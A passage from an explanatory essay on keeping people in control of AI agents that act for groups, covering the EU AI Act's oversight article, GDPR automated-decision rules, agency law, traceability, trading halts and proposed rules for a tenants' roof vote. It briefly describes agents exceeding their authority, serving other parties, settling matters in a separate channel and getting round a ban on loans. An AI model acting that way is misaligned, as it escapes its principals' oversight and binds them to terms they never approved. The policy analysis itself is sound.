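| Seat in the deliberation | The organiser admits people before the options are fixed | Compare the options before and after they spoke | Agents settle the matter in a separate channel |
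| Time to respond | Software delays the action for a set period | Compare the times in the log | Agents outside the rule carry on |

Most existing laws concern one system and one decision, so few address the last column. For example, a tenant can veto the loan her own delegate proposes and still owe money if the delegates of twenty-one neighbours agree to borrow.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

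The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the firm that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, or do both.

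According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand an AI system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and to halt the system in a safe state, for example with a "stop" button. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

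Inspectors can confirm that a stop button exists much more easily than they can find out whether human oversight is effective, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines. They could test effectiveness by planting errors and seeing whether the people overseeing the system catch them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter who has to check 300 rankings on a Friday afternoon may know all about automation bias and still approve them without checking them properly.

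When agents act as a group, stopping one may put it in a safe state but leave the person it represents unsafe. If forty tenants each have an agent bargaining for them and one tenant presses stop, her agent halts but the other thirty-nine keep bargaining, and she may only have given up her vote.

No deployer has had to comply with Article 14 yet. High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review reports a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay should give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

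### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

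Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* reads the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the word "right" in the article could suggest that a person has to object first. Treating it as a prohibition protects people who never learn that a machine decided their case.

The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap because a firm can add a clerk who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said that such rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This helps with chains of agents, where a decision can occur well before a person signs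 off.

Legal protection against automated decisions that significantly affect people helps less when the effect builds up gradually. One agent may shortlist the roofers, another set the guarantee and a third divide the cost, and each step may be too small to affect a tenant significantly on its own. A tenant may also have given explicit consent months earlier, when she signed up for a delegate.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of starting from a prohibition. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that human intervention would become a formality. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the change. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject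 to such decisions, but it also explained that a firm relying on the contract exception may automate a decision that a person could have made. For example, a lender with plenty of staff could still leave loan decisions to software.

The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks were still on hold in late November pending the European Parliament's position, so the wording of Article 22 could change again.

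### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress the discretion of the official who uses the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on. In Green's view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer when critics object and blame that person when something goes wrong.

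Much of the evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from the scores that predict a defendant's risk, but frequently to detain people the tool would have released. Green cites studies in which judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Judges' discretion has also helped legitimize these tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them, though the Wisconsin court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect.

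Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights would fail this test no matter how many people supervised it.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors, so the better lesson may be to find out what made them effective. Another is that people want more from an official than accuracy. A woman who loses a benefit may want to explain herself to someone who has to answer for the decision. That is a good reason to involve a person even if the official makes as many mistakes as the software, but only if the official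 can change the result. Agencies also might not use fewer bad algorithms without oversight rules, since some could use the same ones with nobody watching.

Green's remedy would be harder to apply to groups of agents. A building manager could show that tenants can supervise an orchestrator and forty delegates, but that evidence would be out of date once ten tenants switched to a different agent.

A short calculation shows when reviewing every decision reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of decisions the agent gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review helps only if

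e × c > (1 − e) × w

If a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of good decisions, review helps only when the agent is wrong more than about 7% of the time. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but spoils about 28 good decisions, leaving about 58 errors. The same review can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as agents improve.

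Appeals avoid some of this, because contested decisions are more likely to be wrong. If 30 of 100 contested decisions are errors, the same reviewer corrects 12 of them and wrongly changes about two correct ones. But Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, and many lack the means or knowledge to complain. A deployer could partly make up for this by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested cases and extending each correction to everyone in the same position.

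### What agency law can do for a delegate's owner

Article 14 and Article 22 mainly constrain organisations that use AI on other people. A tenant also needs protection from her own agent's mistakes. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) looks for that protection in the common law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers. In an agency relationship, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents.

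A program cannot consent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an authoritative summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, rests on a similar idea and allows two electronic agents to form a contract that no person has reviewed. A tenant whose AI agent signs her up for a loan may therefore be unable to get out of it by proving that she never saw the terms.

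Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. An agent may have information about its actions that the user lacks, exceed the authority she meant to give it or serve someone else's interests. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent and whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law expects human brokers, who face similar questions, to act as their client would reasonably want, put her interests first and tell her what she needs to know.

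Agency law also protects the other side of a deal. If a principal's own conduct leads a seller to reasonably believe that her agent has authority, she can be bound by the deal even if the agent broke her private instructions. By analogy, a tenant's limits protect her better if the roofer's agent can read them. She could publish "no loans and no contract longer than two years" on her delegate's agent card. She should keep her highest price private, because the roofer would ask for it, and let her payment software enforce that limit.

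Loyalty will be harder to secure. A human lawyer generally cannot act for both sides of a deal without their consent, but the same AI firm could supply agents to both the tenants and the roofer. A law could require firms to disclose this, and inspectors could check the disclosures against customer lists. Kolt doubts that the usual tools, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and act very fast and on a large scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

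### Whose agent is it?

A tenant can enforce these duties only if she can trace an action to someone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a Washington workshop where participants warned of a "traceability crisis". Logging systems are designed on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action, but an agent's work may pass through several tools and organisations before it has any effect.

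The institute uses the term "responsibility anchors" for controls that keep an agent's actions traceable as it moves between systems. Participants also favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage, from configuring the model to deploying the agent. One way to do this is strict liability, under which a party pays for harm without proof of fault. Platforms that bear this liability will restrict what agents can do, while customers who bear it will be slower to use agents.

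In the roof project, each message could name the agent's owner, the firm that runs the agent and the subjects the agent may settle. An auditor could then pick ten clauses of the contract and try to trace each to its source. One careless handover is enough to break the trail, so if each handover preserves the record 95% of the time, a chain of ten preserves it only about 60% of the time.

Identification also disadvantages honest users, since people offered worse terms to players labelled "AI" in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues. A registry could reduce this penalty by storing each agent's identity and revealing it only in a dispute, although the tenants would then know less about whom they were dealing with. The workshop produced proposals but did not test them, so the size of these effects in real negotiations is unknown.

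### Rules for what happens between agents

In January 2026, Jeremiah Bohr argued that most governance frameworks make a category error. They rely on tools such as explanations of single outputs, but the behaviour of coordinating agents emerges from their interaction. For example, each delegate could reasonably explain that it accepted a higher price because the others had, and none of these explanations would reveal that the price had no other basis.

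Bohr proposes "coordination transparency", which combines logging interactions, monitoring coordination live, giving people points where they can intervene, and setting boundary conditions. In the building, the manager could log all messages, use software that raises an alarm when many delegates change position at the same time, let any tenant pause the whole discussion, and bar delegates from agreeing to loans.

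The proposal addresses a real gap, but someone still has to watch the agents. Forty delegates produce far more messages than a volunteer can read, and agents that act as fast as the computers in the flash crash leave no time to step in. A person can use an intervention point in such a case only if software has already slowed the agents down.

### Pauses long enough for people

Finance has the longest experience with rules of this kind. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. After the flash crash, regulators added a five-minute pause for any single share whose price stays outside a set band for 15 seconds.

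These rules specify the trigger, the length of the pause and who has to stop, and regulators can check compliance from the recorded times of trades. They also bind every exchange at once, whereas during the flash crash the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules and other exchanges went on trading them.

A badly designed trading halt can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. Trading ended early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

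Agents might rush to sign a contract before a pause begins, so only events far from normal activity should trigger one, such as a sudden price change or any agreement on a subject that no person has yet seen. The pause also has to be long enough for the people who will use it. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a trader at a screen, but it would be useless to a tenant working a night shift.

### Keeping people in collective decisions

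A citizens' assembly involves members of the public before anyone has settled the options. Organisers choose members by lot, often balancing them by age, sex and region, and the members hear evidence and discuss it over several meetings. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. But in March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on subjects that another assembly had considered, after the government and parliament had chosen their own wording. Because members meet in person, AI agents cannot easily take their places, though an agent that prepares the evidence could steer the discussion.

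Requiring a minimum human turnout prevents a vote from passing on delegates' ballots alone. Officials can check turnout by confirming voters' identities, but the requirement also lets opponents help defeat a measure by not voting. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, so opponents often urge abstention. Five such referendums failed in June 2025 because turnout was only about 30%.

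The same thing could happen in the building. Suppose that the vote on the roof is valid only if at least 21 tenants vote personally, and that 15 tenants support the roof and 8 oppose it. If all 23 vote, it passes by 15 to 8. If the eight opponents stay away, only 15 people vote and it fails. A rule that requires at least 14 votes in favour, and more votes for than against, removes the advantage of staying away, because the roof passes whether or not the opponents vote.

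Labour unions have long relied on ratification. In September 2024, about 95% of voting machinists at Boeing rejected a contract with a 25% pay rise over four years, which their union's leaders had recommended. After a seven-week strike, they accepted one with a 38% rise. Their refusal had force because they could withhold their work. Tenants with a leaking roof and only one bidder for the repair would have much less to gain from refusing. Ratification also needs an active vote, because silence, as on Habermolt, may only mean that nobody checked.

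Some societies reserve certain subjects for a popular vote. In Switzerland, any amendment to the federal constitution must be approved by the voters and by a majority of cantons. A building could reserve decisions on loans, the division of costs and access to people's homes in the same way. The rule adds no work until such a subject comes up, but the people who write it have to foresee which subjects will matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares guiding AI models with guiding judges, quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on two handicaps of regulating the future, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim".

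Agents could also get around such a list unintentionally. A delegate barred from borrowing might agree to a maintenance plan with deferred payments, which is effectively a loan. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the agreements and have the authority to reclassify them.

Of these arrangements, an assembly shapes a decision earliest but involves the fewest people, while ratification can involve everyone, but only after the alternatives have been ruled out. A building or a town could use both, with a list of reserved subjects to determine when they apply. A turnout rule adds little unless delegates cast many of the other votes.

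### Protecting a human role from competition

Caputo argues that AI systems and the law should both empower people to act in the world. Firms may share that aim and still remove people from a process if their rivals do. Suppose two companies compete to manage apartment buildings. One gives tenants a week to consider every large contract. The other lets agents sign the same day, and roofers who value quick answers give it a 3% discount. On a $120,000 roof, that saves $3,600, or $90 for each of 40 tenants. Tenants might think the week is worth more than $90, but if price determines which company manages a building, the first company will lose customers until it drops the week.

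A law that requires every manager to provide the week removes this penalty, much as a market-wide trading halt keeps each exchange from losing trades to the others. This is the best argument for legal protection over voluntary promises, but it is weaker for small or reversible decisions, where most people would probably take the discount.

The law would also have drawbacks. The delay would affect everyone, including tenants who did not want it, and a week's wait could let a leak damage the flat below. People may also use the time to make a worse decision than the agents would have made. Mandatory human sign-off can preserve jobs in which people merely sign. A national law does not bind competitors in other countries.

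That last limit is especially serious in military affairs. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported the same month that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

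The American and Chinese phrases differ in meaning. A person can be "involved" by supplying a reading or confirming a target that software chose, while "control" suggests the power to choose otherwise. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower commitment, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements includes a way for one country to check the other's conduct. They may still help officials on each side resist pressure for faster automation, but a country that expects to lose a war if it waits for a person to decide has a strong reason to break its promise.

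### Rules for the forty tenants

EU law would give the tenants little protection, even if their building were in the EU. The AI Act does not list a vote on a roof as a high-risk use. Article 22 of the GDPR might help a tenant if software alone set her share of the cost, because a debt is a legal effect, but it would not give her a say in whether to replace the roof. The tenants would have to write most of their protection into the building's own rules.

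They could begin by sending each household one notice, on paper for anyone who prefers it. The notice would list what the delegates may settle, which firms run them and what happens if a tenant does nothing. A few days later, the manager could phone five tenants to check that they understood it.

Seven tenants, chosen by lot, would then meet for two evenings with an independent surveyor's report. They would choose which plans the agents may pursue, such as a patch, a new roof paid for in equal shares, or a new roof for which the top floor pays more. The tenants would still decide on loans, the division of costs, entry to flats, and contracts longer than two years. The manager could immediately spend up to $2,000 on a tarpaulin and emergency repairs so that nobody had to live under the leak during the deliberations.

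The delegates would collect bids and negotiate within those limits. Each message would identify the agent that sent it and state its authority. Any tenant could pause all the delegates for a day, but only once, so that a single opponent could not block the work indefinitely. The tenants would have seven days to compare the best contract with the runner-up. Approval would need at least 14 personal votes in favour and more votes for than against. Delegates' votes would be advisory. If the vote failed because too few tenants took part, the seven panel members would choose between the two contracts.

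As a last step, a tenant who thought her share was wrong, or could not afford it, would have 14 days to appeal to three neighbours, and she would not have to pay until they answered. The manager would keep a small reserve for successful appeals, because otherwise each reduction would change the shares of thirty-nine other people.

If the seven panel members each spend four hours and every tenant spends half an hour on the notice and vote, the process takes 48 hours of people's time. At $30 an hour, that is $1,440, or 1.2% of the price of the roof. The same process would not be worthwhile for a broken light in the stairwell, which the manager's agent can replace without a vote.

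The rules would not guarantee a good decision. The tenants might vote for a patch because it is cheap this year, then have to pay for a new roof three years later. The surveyor's report makes that mistake less likely. The building also has no power over the roofers' agents. It can refuse to deal with any agent that does not identify its owner, but if only two or three roofers accept that condition, the tenants may get fewer bids and pay a higher price.
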